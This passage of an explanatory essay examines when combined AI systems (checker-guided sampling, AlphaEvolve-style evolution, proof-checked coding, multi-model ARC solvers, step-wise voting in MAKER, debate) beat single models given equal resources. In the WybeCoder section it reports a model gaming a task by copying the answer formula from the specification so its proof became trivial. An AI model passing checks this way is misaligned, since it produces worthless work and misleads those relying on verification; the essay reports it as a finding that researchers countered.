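The checker also has to reject nearly all wrong answers. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 2% of the wrong ones. If the model produces 100 right answers and 9,900 wrong ones in 10,000 tries, the checker accepts the 100 right answers and 198 wrong ones. Only about a third of the accepted answers are right, and making more tries doesn't change that share. For nine out of ten accepted answers to be right, the checker could accept only about one wrong answer in 890. Harder problems need even better checkers. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 tries, fewer than 5% of the answers the same checker accepts are right.

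A system of this kind easily beats a single try by its model. But if the union baseline counts all 300 tries, the system cannot exceed it, because the checker only selects from what the model has already produced. The system can exceed that baseline only if the results of checking influence later tries.

### Feeding the results back

In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch gained a new ability by combining a language model with an automatic evaluator. The model wrote variations on the best programs found so far, the evaluator ran and scored them, and the better ones went into later prompts. One of the resulting programs built a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The largest set known before had 496.

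AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies the same idea more widely. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as a population of programs that improves through a process like natural selection. The system picks earlier programs from a database and asks language models to modify them. It then runs and scores the new versions and keeps the best. Its uses include scheduling work in data centres, simplifying computer circuits and searching for mathematical constructions.

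AlphaEvolve needs an evaluator to decide which programs to keep, so removing feedback from earlier results is a more informative test than removing the evaluator. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes an open-source system of the same type, includes a control that does this by repeatedly sending the model the original prompt and starting solution. On the problem of packing 32 circles into a square, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's published result. With 26 circles, a simple form of evolution matched the full system but needed more than twice as many evaluations. Feedback can therefore reduce the number of evaluations a search needs, and sometimes leads to better solutions than the same model finds by repetition. This is evidence that the arrangement itself adds value, although the control still uses the evaluator to pick its best answer.

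Adding a research component can improve results further. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) added a step that looks up relevant research before the model proposes a change. On a task about predicting the properties of molecules, the starting program scored 0.791. Evolution raised this to 0.797 without the research step and 0.815 with it. On a circle-packing task, the scores were 2.735 without the step and 2.981 with it. The research step uses additional computation, which may explain part of the gain.

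People contribute more to AlphaEvolve's results than the word "evolution" suggests. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer has to provide an initial program, the evaluator and instructions based on expert knowledge. Writing a good evaluator can be the hardest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Nobody knows in advance which program the system will find, but its users have specified exactly what the program should be good at, so the system's ability to search for a solution is expected even though the solution itself may be a surprise.

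### When the checker is a proof

Formal proof checking comes closest to the perfect checker in the example. In *WybeCoder*, Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs together with proofs that the programs meet their specifications. An automatic solver handles the routine parts of a proof, and the model tries to prove the rest in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. When a proof fails, the model receives the error message and can change the proof or the program.

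The best version of WybeCoder used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and solved 74.1% of the problems in Verina, a test of verified programming. In an earlier evaluation that Gloeckle and colleagues cite, the same model solved 10%. That evaluation also used Lean, but it had no solver and gave the model 16 rounds of correction. WybeCoder made 16 separate attempts at each problem with up to 32 rounds in each, for a maximum of 512 rounds. The two scores therefore differ in both the components and the amount of computation. Neither score shows what the model can do without a checker, and no score on this test could, because a program counts as verified only after something has checked its proof.

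Even a faultless proof checker can accept a worthless answer, because it checks only whether the program meets its specification. One Verina problem asks for a program that counts the numbers below a threshold. The specification already contained a formula for the count, so the model copied it into its program, and the proof became trivial. Gloeckle and colleagues responded with rules about what a real solution must look like, and used a language model to enforce them. This language model could make mistakes, so the system no longer relied only on the error-free checking that was its main attraction.

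The need for a checker also limits where such systems work. According to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), they can reach only the parts of science that have an evaluator, such as algorithms, proofs and code. No program can score a new theory of inflation in a few seconds, so a thousand drafts of one are little use to someone who cannot tell which is right.

### Combining models from several companies

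ARC-AGI-2, an earlier ARC Prize test, consists of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Two systems have tried to solve these puzzles by combining models from different companies.

*Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) describes a search method for a single model, which the Japanese company Sakana AI used as its starting point. At each step, the model either produces a new answer or tries to improve an existing one. The method needs a score for every answer, such as the share of test cases that a program passes. It uses past scores to estimate how well each option will do, then favours the promising ones while sometimes trying those with little data. On programming and machine-learning tasks, it did better than repeatedly asking the model the same question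 with the same budget.

The multi-model version also chooses which model to use. According to VentureBeat, it begins with an even mix and shifts work to whichever model is doing well on the problem. Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1-0528 together outperformed each model alone "by a large margin". Neurohive's *TreeQuest Framework* reports that the combination solved more than 30% of 120 puzzles.

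Sakana AI plotted the scores against the number of model calls. This is only a partial test against the equal-resource baseline, because a call to one model may cost much more than a call to another. The company also claims that the combination passed the union, and describes a puzzle on which o4-mini gave a wrong answer that the other two models used as a hint to find the right one. But the headline score counts a puzzle as solved if any of 250 tries was correct, while the official rules allow two guesses. The score therefore shows that the combination can produce more right answers, but doesn't measure whether it can recognise them.

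*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) is mainly about recognising correct answers among many candidates. Land, an independent researcher, built a system that uses GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 to produce up to 29 candidate answers to each puzzle. Some candidates come from a text version of the puzzle, some from a picture of it, and some from a program the model writes to transform the grid. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then each read all the candidates with their full reasoning and choose two answers. The answers with the most support become the final guesses.

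On puzzles that ARC Prize keeps private, Land's system scored 72.9%, while its strongest member, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, scored 52.9%. The system cost $38.99 per puzzle, compared with $1.90 for GPT-5.2 alone, though failed calls and retries probably raised the system's cost in that run. On the public puzzles, the system cost $19.69 per puzzle, still about ten times as much as the single model. Land did not test how well GPT-5.2 would perform alone with the same budget.

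On the public puzzles, the system fell short of the union of its candidates. At least one candidate was right on 144 of the 167 test grids (86.2%), while the system got 128 right (76.6%). The judges still did better than a majority vote, which would have got 120 right. In one case, 12 candidates agreed on one wrong answer and eight on another, but the judges included the only right candidate's answer in their two guesses.

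On one of the 167 grids, the system was right although all the candidates were wrong. The puzzle contained "rooms" and arrows that showed which room to recolour. No candidate had the whole rule right, but some had understood the rooms and others the arrows, and a judge combined these parts. This shows that a system can solve a puzzle that no member solved, but the judges wrote new answers of their own 17 times and gained only this grid.

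The system may not have needed models from three companies, since GPT-5.2 produced 21 of the 29 candidates and did all the judging. Using different versions of the puzzle seems to have mattered at least as much as using different models. Of the 130 grids with all 29 candidates available, six were solved only by picture-based candidates, seven only by programs, and two only by text-based candidates. One puzzle involves magnifying a small region, which is easy to see in a picture, and none of the 11 programs got it right. A single model can thus act as several complementary components if it gets the problem in different forms.

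Land also tried dividing the work into stages, with one step to identify the objects in the grid and later steps to find the rule and apply it. He dropped this because the later steps misinterpreted the earlier steps' descriptions, whether long or short. This is an example of handoff loss, in which information or reliability disappears when one agent passes a summary of its work to another. The judges in Land's system instead read the complete reasoning, which can be up to 80,000 tokens long.

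Land spent several months on the design and made the final adjustments using the public puzzles. The system scored only about three points lower on the private puzzles, which suggests that he hadn't just fitted it to the public ones. He expects the advantage of such combinations to shrink as single models improve, and notes that models released after his submission had already narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost.

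### A workbench for mathematics

Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician combines memory, checking and specialised tools in one system. In *AI co-mathematician*, Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026) describe a coordinating agent that discusses the problem with the user and divides it into parallel lines of work. Each line has its own coordinator, which can call on agents that search the literature, write code or attempt proofs. Other agents review the results. All the agents share a file system, which also records failed approaches.

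Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the co-mathematician on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems that professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote as short research projects. It solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is based on, scored 19%. The co-mathematician solved three problems that no system had solved in earlier tests, and failed on two that at least one other system had solved.

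Two problems from a separate internal test show where the gain came from. In one, about tilings, the co-mathematician turned the question into a logic puzzle and gave it to a specialised solver, while Gemini alone attempted a much harder theoretical argument. In the other, the co-mathematician looked up the exact conditions of a theorem that the models working alone had misapplied. The model gains these abilities from its tools, its memory and the time to use them.

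The comparison does not show how much of these gains came from extra computation. Epoch's usual harness lets a model run Python programs but limits how much text it can produce. The co-mathematician had no such limit and could work on a problem for up to 48 hours. No earlier system had solved three of the problems it solved, but Gemini might have solved some of them with a similar budget. Human design also contributed, because Zheng and colleagues designed the reviews and the division of work by studying how mathematicians operate.

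The reviewers are imperfect checkers, and the problem is worse here than in the calculation with independent tries because an agent whose proof fails review can revise and resubmit it. Zheng and colleagues found that revision sometimes produced an argument that was still wrong but had no error the reviewers could detect. In other cases the agents never agreed, and their reasoning became less reliable as the cycle continued. Both problems resulted from the interaction, so testing a single proof attempt or a single review would not have revealed them.

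A single newer model has since overtaken the system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 98% on Tier 4. Epoch AI corrected the problem set between the two results, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections could hardly explain a 50-point difference. The results came only a few months apart, which suggests that an ability that requires combining components at one time may soon depend much less on combining them.

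### Connecting a model to a laboratory

A model can suggest which chemicals to mix, but someone or something has to mix them and measure the result.

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory to find a cheaper way of making proteins outside living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients, the laboratory prepared and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures. The companies reported that the best mixture cut the cost of making a test protein by 40% compared with the previous best published result.

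As with the parcel-sorting system, the parts differ in kind, so the combination passes every baseline automatically. It would be more useful to know how much GPT-5 contributed. Measuring that would require using the same laboratory to test the same number of mixtures, chosen by human experts or an ordinary optimisation program. The ability was also foreseen, since people chose the goal and built the system to pursue it.

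The measurements act as the checker in this system, and they have errors too. When a laboratory tests 36,000 mixtures, the best reading is probably due partly to random error. Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring the mixtures with the best readings again.

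## How can many fallible copies be more reliable than one?

Measuring the same mixture twice helps because random errors rarely repeat. A system can likewise give one task to several copies of a component and compare their answers. Because the copies have the same abilities, this makes the system more reliable but doesn't add new abilities. On a long enough task, reliability determines whether the system can finish.

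### Majority votes

The Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem describes a group that votes on a question with one right and one wrong answer. It assumes that all members have the same chance of being right and that they err independently, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If each member is right more than half the time, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows. That chance falls if each member is right less than half the time.

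The majority of five voters is right when five, four or three of them are right. If each voter is independently right 70% of the time, the chance of this is 0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or about 84%. If each is right only 40% of the time, the chance falls to about 32%.

Von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures given in 1952, published in 1956) takes up a harder problem, in which the part that counts the votes can also fail. His vote counter was a "majority organ", a component with three inputs that outputs whatever signal at least two of them carry. If three copies of a machine each err 10% of the time, independently, at least two err together 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² − 2 × 0.1³ = 0.028). A majority organ that itself fails 1% of the time raises the error rate to about 3.7%, still much lower than a single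 machine's 10%.

A long computation passes through many such stages. Von Neumann showed that if the organ fails more than one time in six, errors build up until the output is no better than a coin toss. Below that level, the error can settle at a stable value. His full proof, which covers any network, requires components that fail less than 0.73% of the time. If they fail 0.41% of the time, the error of the whole network stays at 2%, however long the computation.

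Von Neumann called this construction impractical, because each further operation in the longest chain roughly triples the number of components. A chain of 20 operations would need about 3.5 billion. He proposed "multiplexing" instead, which replaces each wire with a large bundle of wires that should all carry the same signal. At regular points, majority votes among groups of three wires bring the bundle closer to agreement. If 21% of the wires are wrong before a vote, about 12% are wrong after it. Each vote's result goes out on three wires, so a mistake appears on all three. Von Neumann therefore shuffled the wires before the next vote to keep the errors within each group independent.

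Voting is easier in one respect in today's AI systems, because an ordinary program counts the votes and almost never miscounts. But shuffling cannot make the errors of a language model's copies independent when those errors come from the model itself.

### Training on each other's mistakes

Simple voting doesn't change the voters. A system can do more if it trains its members one after another, focusing the training of later members on what earlier ones got wrong.

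Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, distinguishes two standards for a program that learns a rule from labelled examples. A task is strongly learnable if, given enough examples, the program will very probably find a rule that is right on all but an arbitrarily small share of cases. It is weakly learnable if the program can find a rule at least slightly better than guessing. Schapire announced in the conference version, *Strength of weak learnability* (1989), that the two standards are equivalent, and gave a method for turning a weak learner into a strong one. Researchers call such methods boosting.

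Schapire's method trains three rules and combines them by majority vote. The first learns from ordinary examples. The second learns from examples chosen so that the first rule is right on exactly half of them, which makes copying the first rule useless. The third learns only from examples on which the first two disagree.

If each rule is wrong on 40% of the kind of examples it trained on, the majority is wrong on 3 × 0.4² − 2 × 0.4³ = 35.2% of ordinary cases. This is von Neumann's formula for three independent voters, but it holds here without assuming independence, because the choice of training examples has the same effect. Building each of the three rules by the same method lowers the error to 28%, and further rounds lower it to 20%, 10% and 3%. Reaching 3% takes 243 simple rules.

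A group of language-model copies rarely meets the conditions for boosting. Boosting requires training examples with known answers, and each member must be trained separately. The weak learner must also beat guessing on any mixture of examples, including one with only the hardest cases. Most systems built from copies of a finished model therefore use some form of voting.

### Why long tasks need votes at every step

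A model that is right 99% of the time scores well on most tests. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, the model completes about 37% of its attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰). With 1,000 steps it completes about one in 23,000, and with a million steps it has practically no chance.

Voting after each step removes a mistake before the next step builds on it. In a task of a million steps, voting only on the finished product does not help, because nearly every attempt contains mistakes. One efficient rule is to keep asking copies for an answer until one answer has k more votes than any other. When the copies agree, the vote ends after k answers, and only disputed steps need more.

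With two possible answers, there is a short way to calculate how often this rule succeeds. Let p be the chance that a single vote is right. For every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by k, there is a mirror image in which each right vote becomes wrong and each wrong vote right. The winning sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1−p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so the chance that the right answer wins is

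1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)ᵏ).

For a model that is right 99% of the time, the odds on a single vote are 99 to 1. Each further vote in the required lead multiplies the odds by 99:

| Required lead (k) | Odds that a step is right | Expected mistakes in a million steps | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 to 1 | 10,000 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 9,801 to 1 | 102 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 970,299 to 1 | 1 | 36% |
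| 4 | 96 million to 1 | 0.01 | 99% |

A lead of three takes about 3.1 votes per step on average and a lead of four takes about 4.1, so a third more votes raises the chance of success from 36% to 99%. Always collecting nine votes and taking the majority would be nearly as reliable as a lead of four, but would take more than twice as many votes. Longer tasks need only slightly larger leads. A lead of six would give the same model a 99.9% chance of finishing a billion steps.

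### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER, which was built around this rule and tested on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models that tried to write out the whole solution were reliable up to five or six disks, after which their success rate dropped to zero.

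MAKER makes a separate request to the model for every move. Each request contains the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy for choosing the next one. The model returns a move and the resulting position, and the next request starts from there. Meyerson and colleagues call each request a "microagent", though it has no loop or tools of its own. Because the requests are separate, none of them includes the thousands of earlier moves, which would tend to make the model's output less reliable.

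The team first measured how often several models got single moves wrong, then used the formula to estimate what a full run would cost with each. Some small models made about as few mistakes as more expensive reasoning models. The team chose OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, which it estimated would be thousands of dollars cheaper than the other proprietary models, and set the required lead at three votes. Cognizant (2025), the company behind the project, said it was surprising that the small models were such good value. With three votes on every move, a full run still takes more than 3.1 million requests.

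The system also rejects any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format before counting votes. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in 10, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones. In one long answer, the model misread the position early on, found three legal moves where there should have been one, and repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of space. The filter checks that all 20 disks are present in the new position, but not that the move is legal, so the voting has to catch illegal moves.

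Communication engineers distinguish an error from an "erasure", a message that the receiver knows is missing. Rejecting a suspect answer turns a possible error into an erasure, and the system can ask again. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) develops a theory for networks whose parts fail only by erasure. The paper finds the same design principle in MAKER but describes the similarity as only structural, because MAKER relies on random repetition, whereas the theory assumes definite checks.

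MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. If each vote has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run when the winning move must lead by three votes. Without voting, the same model would make about 1,000 mistakes. The system exceeds the union of its copies on the whole puzzle, because no copy working alone would finish it, although voting cannot take the system beyond that union on any single move.

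Meyerson and colleagues describe this as a "multi-agent advantage", meaning a solution that a single agent could not reach. But their experiment excluded tools. A single agent that can run code could write a short program that produces the same list of moves with very little computation. They accept this, but say they chose the puzzle to study how reliable language models can be without tools.

### Who supplied the plan?

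People did much of the thinking for MAKER. They made each move a separate step and put a complete two-rule strategy in every request. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the system moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move with another disk. A critic can fairly say that the system followed instructions very reliably but showed no ability to solve a problem.

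Meyerson and colleagues reply that they separated "insight" from "execution" because an experiment that mixes them cannot show which one failed. They add that language models suggested this strategy most often when they weren't given one. This helps their case, but suggesting a well-known method for a famous puzzle is much easier than finding a method for a new problem.

They also ran a small experiment in which the system made its own plan. Some agents split a multiplication into two simpler problems, others voted on the proposed splits, and others solved the pieces and combined the results. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers without a mistake and reached the 95% target for six-digit numbers. Schools teach ways to break up a multiplication, so the experiment is weak evidence about tasks that nobody knows how to divide. Meyerson and colleagues leave open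 whether there are important problems for which a suitable division is impossible or impractical to find.

A good plan also has to produce steps on which voting works, which means the model's most common answer must be correct at every step. An average success rate can't establish this.

### When every copy fails on the same step

Suppose one model has a 1% chance of random error at every step, while a second always fails on the same 0.5% of steps and has a 0.5% chance of random error on the rest. Both are right about 99% of the time, so they would score about the same on a test that asks each question once. If each model's answers are put to a vote at every step until one leads by four, the first model has a 99% chance of finishing a million steps without error. The second would get about 5,000 of those steps wrong however many votes it cast. Even a task of 1,000 steps has only a 0.7% chance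 (0.995¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing none of the steps the second model always fails. On a test of separate questions, voting would raise that model's score from about 99% to at most 99.5%.

These are correlated errors, mistakes that several components make on the same items. They can make a vote fail even if they don't occur every time. If the model gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time at some step and the right answer the other 40%, a vote that requires a lead of three picks the right answer in only 23% of cases, and one that requires a lead of ten in fewer than 2%. As in Condorcet's theorem, more votes make the result worse when each vote is more likely to be wrong than right.

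Meyerson and colleagues looked for correlated errors before their full run. They ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves and found no move that it got wrong both times. This was encouraging, but a sample that size could easily have missed a rare problem. If the model always failed on one move in 100,000, the full puzzle would contain about ten such moves, and there would be a 90% chance that the sample included none of them.

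Some errors in the full run were correlated. If errors were independent, the first two votes would be expected to both be wrong on no more than one or two moves. This happened on many more moves when the team accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, and on fewer when it rejected such answers. Rejecting them raised average accuracy only slightly, so it helped mainly by removing errors that tended to occur together.

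Move 10,241 needed 18 votes, far more than any other. In two of the sample answers, the model went wrong by reading one peg's list of disks from the wrong end. The request listed the disks from bottom to top, but the model took disk 14 to be the top disk when it was actually disk 2, and put disk 13 there. The two answers recorded the resulting position differently. MAKER counts votes together only when they match exactly, so the same mistake was split between two candidates, which made it easier for the right answer to win.

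Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested step-by-step voting on a less regular puzzle called Checkers Jumping. Two sets of n pieces face each other along a single row and have to change places by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (n+1)² − 1 moves, which is only 195 for n = 13. The researchers again put the best strategy in the prompt and required a lead of three votes, but did not use MAKER's filter. These are some of the shares of runs that reached the end without a mistake:

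| Model | Pieces per side | Moves | Voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 with voting never solved the puzzle with 15 pieces per side but nearly always solved the one with 16, which takes more steps, so the number of steps can't explain the failures. Pushkin and Abbé found that the model's error rate was near zero on most moves, but that it was wrong more than half the time on a few "hard steps". On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate never exceeded 8% at any step, which explains why voting works so well there.

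LEAD, the method in the last column, first asks for several independent answers and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they differ, the model works out eight moves at a time, starting both from the current position and from the one before it, and the system votes on what these sequences have in common. A wrong move may lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. Some hard steps also become easier when the model reaches them from an earlier position. LEAD keeps the decomposition but restores some of the context that MAKER removes. It would still accept a mistake that every copy makes, because it doesn't check unanimous answers any further.

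The hard steps largely differed from model to model. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that combining models could therefore improve reliability on long tasks, though they did not test this.

### How often do different models share mistakes?

Replacing copies with different models helps only if their errors differ, and several studies have measured this on multiple-choice tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a test with more than 12,000 questions. On 160 of them, all 37 models were wrong. Which wrong answers they chose is stronger evidence of shared errors, since all the models could fail a question just because it is very hard. If they had picked at random among nine wrong options, about 23% of them should have chosen the most popular one. But on one question all 37 picked the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did.

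Some of this agreement came from flaws in the test. When a question or its official answer is flawed, good models may agree because they are all correct. Measurements of shared errors can therefore exaggerate the problem, especially for strong models, which make few other mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covered many more models, including 349 from one public leaderboard and 71 from another. It measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. On questions with four options, two models that guessed at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Two related models from Meta agreed 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company had announced any connection between them. Using models from different companies therefore doesn't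 guarantee independent errors.

The same study found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. But they also make fewer errors, so a group of them may still be more reliable than a varied group of weak models.

Models can also agree often because a question has one very tempting wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that accounts for this. Each model answers every question five times, which gives 25 pairs of answers per question for any two models. Among the pairs with at least one wrong answer, the measure is the share in which both models gave the same wrong answer.

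Suppose two models each answer a question five times. One is wrong twice and the other three times, always with the same wrong answer. Of the 25 ways to pair their answers, both are wrong in 2 × 3 = 6 and both are right in another 6, so 19 pairs contain at least one mistake. The score is the share of those 19 in which both models make the same mistake, 6/19 or 32%. The study compares this with the score expected from the two models' error rates and from how often the remaining models agree on a wrong answer. If those others agree half the time, the expected score is about 16%, so the pair shares twice as many mistakes as expected on that question.

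## Does a team of agents beat one agent given the same resources?

A vote only counts answers that the members reached separately, so shared mistakes limit what it can achieve. Agents that read one another's work could also find each other's mistakes, pass on information or divide a long task. But messages take computation too, so a fair test compares the team with the equal-resource baseline, a single agent that uses as much computation as the whole team.

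### What a fair comparison requires

In a debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and then revise their own. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared this with simple voting. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, averaged their results over 14 pairings of a model with a test:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One run | 67.0% |
| Vote over five runs | 74.7% |
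| Debate among five agents | 71.5% |

On average, a vote on the five debaters' initial answers improves on a single run by more than the 4.5 points that debate seems to add. The vote also costs less, because the debaters can stop after giving those answers.

The vote used fewer resources than the debate, which makes the comparison more convincing. If a method that uses fewer resources does at least as well, the team's extra resources brought no gain. To show that teamwork helps, researchers must compare the team with a baseline that uses at least as many resources.

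A fair comparison between a team and a single agent has to count tokens, not just calls to the model. A debate with five agents and three rounds takes 15 calls, but in each of the last two rounds every agent also reads the other four agents' answers, so the agents read 40 answers in total. If an answer makes up half the tokens in an ordinary call, reading 40 answers uses as many tokens as 20 more calls. By this count, the single agent should get 35 tries.

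Tokens are only one of the resources a team uses, and no experiment can give a team and a single agent equal amounts of all of them. Agents working in parallel may finish sooner while using more tokens, so a team can be worth using even if it is no more accurate.

### Why debate adds so little to a vote

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model in which an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that it may go up or down, but its expected value after the next round is the same as its value now.

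Suppose three of five agents have the right answer, and each then copies the answer of a randomly chosen member of the team. Each agent now has a 60% chance of being right, so the expected number of right answers is still three. But a majority vote, which would have been right before the copying, is now right only 68% of the time, because the right answer may no longer have a majority.

Real agents may do better than random copying if they can recognise a good argument. Debate then helps if it corrects more mistakes than it creates. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent switches to the right answer 20% of the time, and a right agent switches to a wrong one 10% of the time. The two effects balance when two thirds of the agents are right. A team that starts with 50% right improves towards 67%, while a team that starts with 80% right declines towards it. The same switching rates can therefore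 help a weak model and harm a strong one. This fits the medical test by Alballa and colleagues, in which the stronger model lost slightly more right answers than it gained. A checker that blocks most switches from right to wrong answers raises the balance point towards 100%.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a debate among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro. The debate scored 56.7%, while a vote over 16 separate answers scored 58.1% with fewer tokens. Given the uncertainty, debate could still be up to 3.5 points better than voting. After the debate, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer to 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five copies that answered separately, so the discussion made their errors more correlated.

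In another version, each agent read messages about a different question from the one it was answering. Accuracy was 55.0%, less than two points lower than with relevant messages. Combining Llama with a model from another company made the members' errors less alike but raised the vote's accuracy by only 0.3 points.

### The argument for a single agent

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, make a more general argument against teams. They use the data processing inequality, a theorem which states that processing data cannot increase the information the data contain about something else. The argument has four steps:

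1. Let Y be the right answer, and let C be everything the single agent can read, including the question, any documents and its own earlier reasoning.
2. In a team, one agent reads C and writes a message M, and another agent answers from M.
3. The message may leave out part of what C reveals about Y, but it cannot add anything. In symbols, I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where I measures how much one thing reveals about another.
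4. The best possible answer based on C is therefore right at least as often as the best possible answer based on M. The single agent could always write the same message for itself, ignore everything else and answer as the other agent would have.

A team can lose information when one agent passes work to another, and it avoids this only if its messages keep everything that matters. For example, if a summary of a contract leaves out an exception, no later agent can recover the exception from the summary.

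The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of all the text in its context, but real models miss things in long texts. The argument also assumes that the team receives no outside information that the single agent could not get, such as a search result.

The theorem also covers only information, not the work of using it. A long multiplication problem contains all the information needed to find its product, but someone still has to work it out. Similarly, a model's reasoning adds no information to the question, yet models answer better after reasoning. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a similar result and notes that it does not settle whether debate or voting does better with the same number of tokens, which only experiments can settle.

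Tran and Kiela ran such experiments on multi-hop questions, which require a chain of facts, such as the birthplace of the director of a particular film. They used four models and gave the single agent and each team the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model produces while reasoning before it answers. In the sequential team, a planner splits the question into steps, workers pass their results along, and a last agent combines them. In the team with parallel roles, two solvers, a fact finder and a sceptic work at the same time. These are some of the average scores:

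| Thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential team | Parallel roles | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

All three teams beat the single agent at 100 tokens, but this limit is too low for either arrangement to produce useful reasoning. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent leads by three points or more. At 10,000 tokens, it is less than one point ahead of two of the teams. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder of the two tests, debate scored 45.8% and the single agent 42.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The results support the claim that one agent usually does at least as well as a team, but they don't show that teams do much worse when both have a large token budget.

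The budgets were also upper limits, and the single agent generally used fewer tokens than the teams. For the Gemini models, Tran and Kiela could only estimate how much reasoning took place.

Out of 1,175 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash working alone solved 124 that the sequential team missed, and the team solved 72 that the single agent missed. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other candidates as the single agent. This helped when the single agent gave up too early, but it also led the team away from the question. In 23 of the team's failures, the right answer appeared in its reasoning but not in its final answer.

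Tran and Kiela also damaged the text to see what happens when a single agent can't use its context well. The single agent was still ahead when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random words, but the sequential team was clearly better when they replaced 70% or blanked out 70%. The single agent stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, which is a more realistic problem than random words. These results support the premise about context more than the use of teams, because few real documents have most of their words replaced.

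### What happens across many studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies that tested 516 multi-agent configurations. Five of the studies compared teams with both a single run and a vote over several runs. Teams beat the single run in 123 of these comparisons, but in 53 of those they did not beat the vote. Across all comparisons with a vote or a baseline with the same budget, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average and did not score higher in 74% of cases.

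The gap depends heavily on the baseline. Teams were 5.1 points behind votes, but the studies often did not check whether the two used the same resources. Against baselines with a matched budget, teams were only 1.2 points behind, which is closer to a tie than a clear defeat, though this figure comes from just two studies. In one of them, by Tran and Kiela, teams trailed by 0.7 points on average but led by 0.2 when the sequential team was excluded.

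The nine studies are not a random sample either. Six were sceptical checks of claims about teams, and one supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. The audit used only 18 comparisons from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which covers up to 260 configurations. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore says that the average does not estimate how often coordination helps in general. Developers who test their own systems, by contrast, have an incentive to report that they work. For example, one method was 8.9 points ahead in the paper that introduced it but 2.4 points behind in a later audit.

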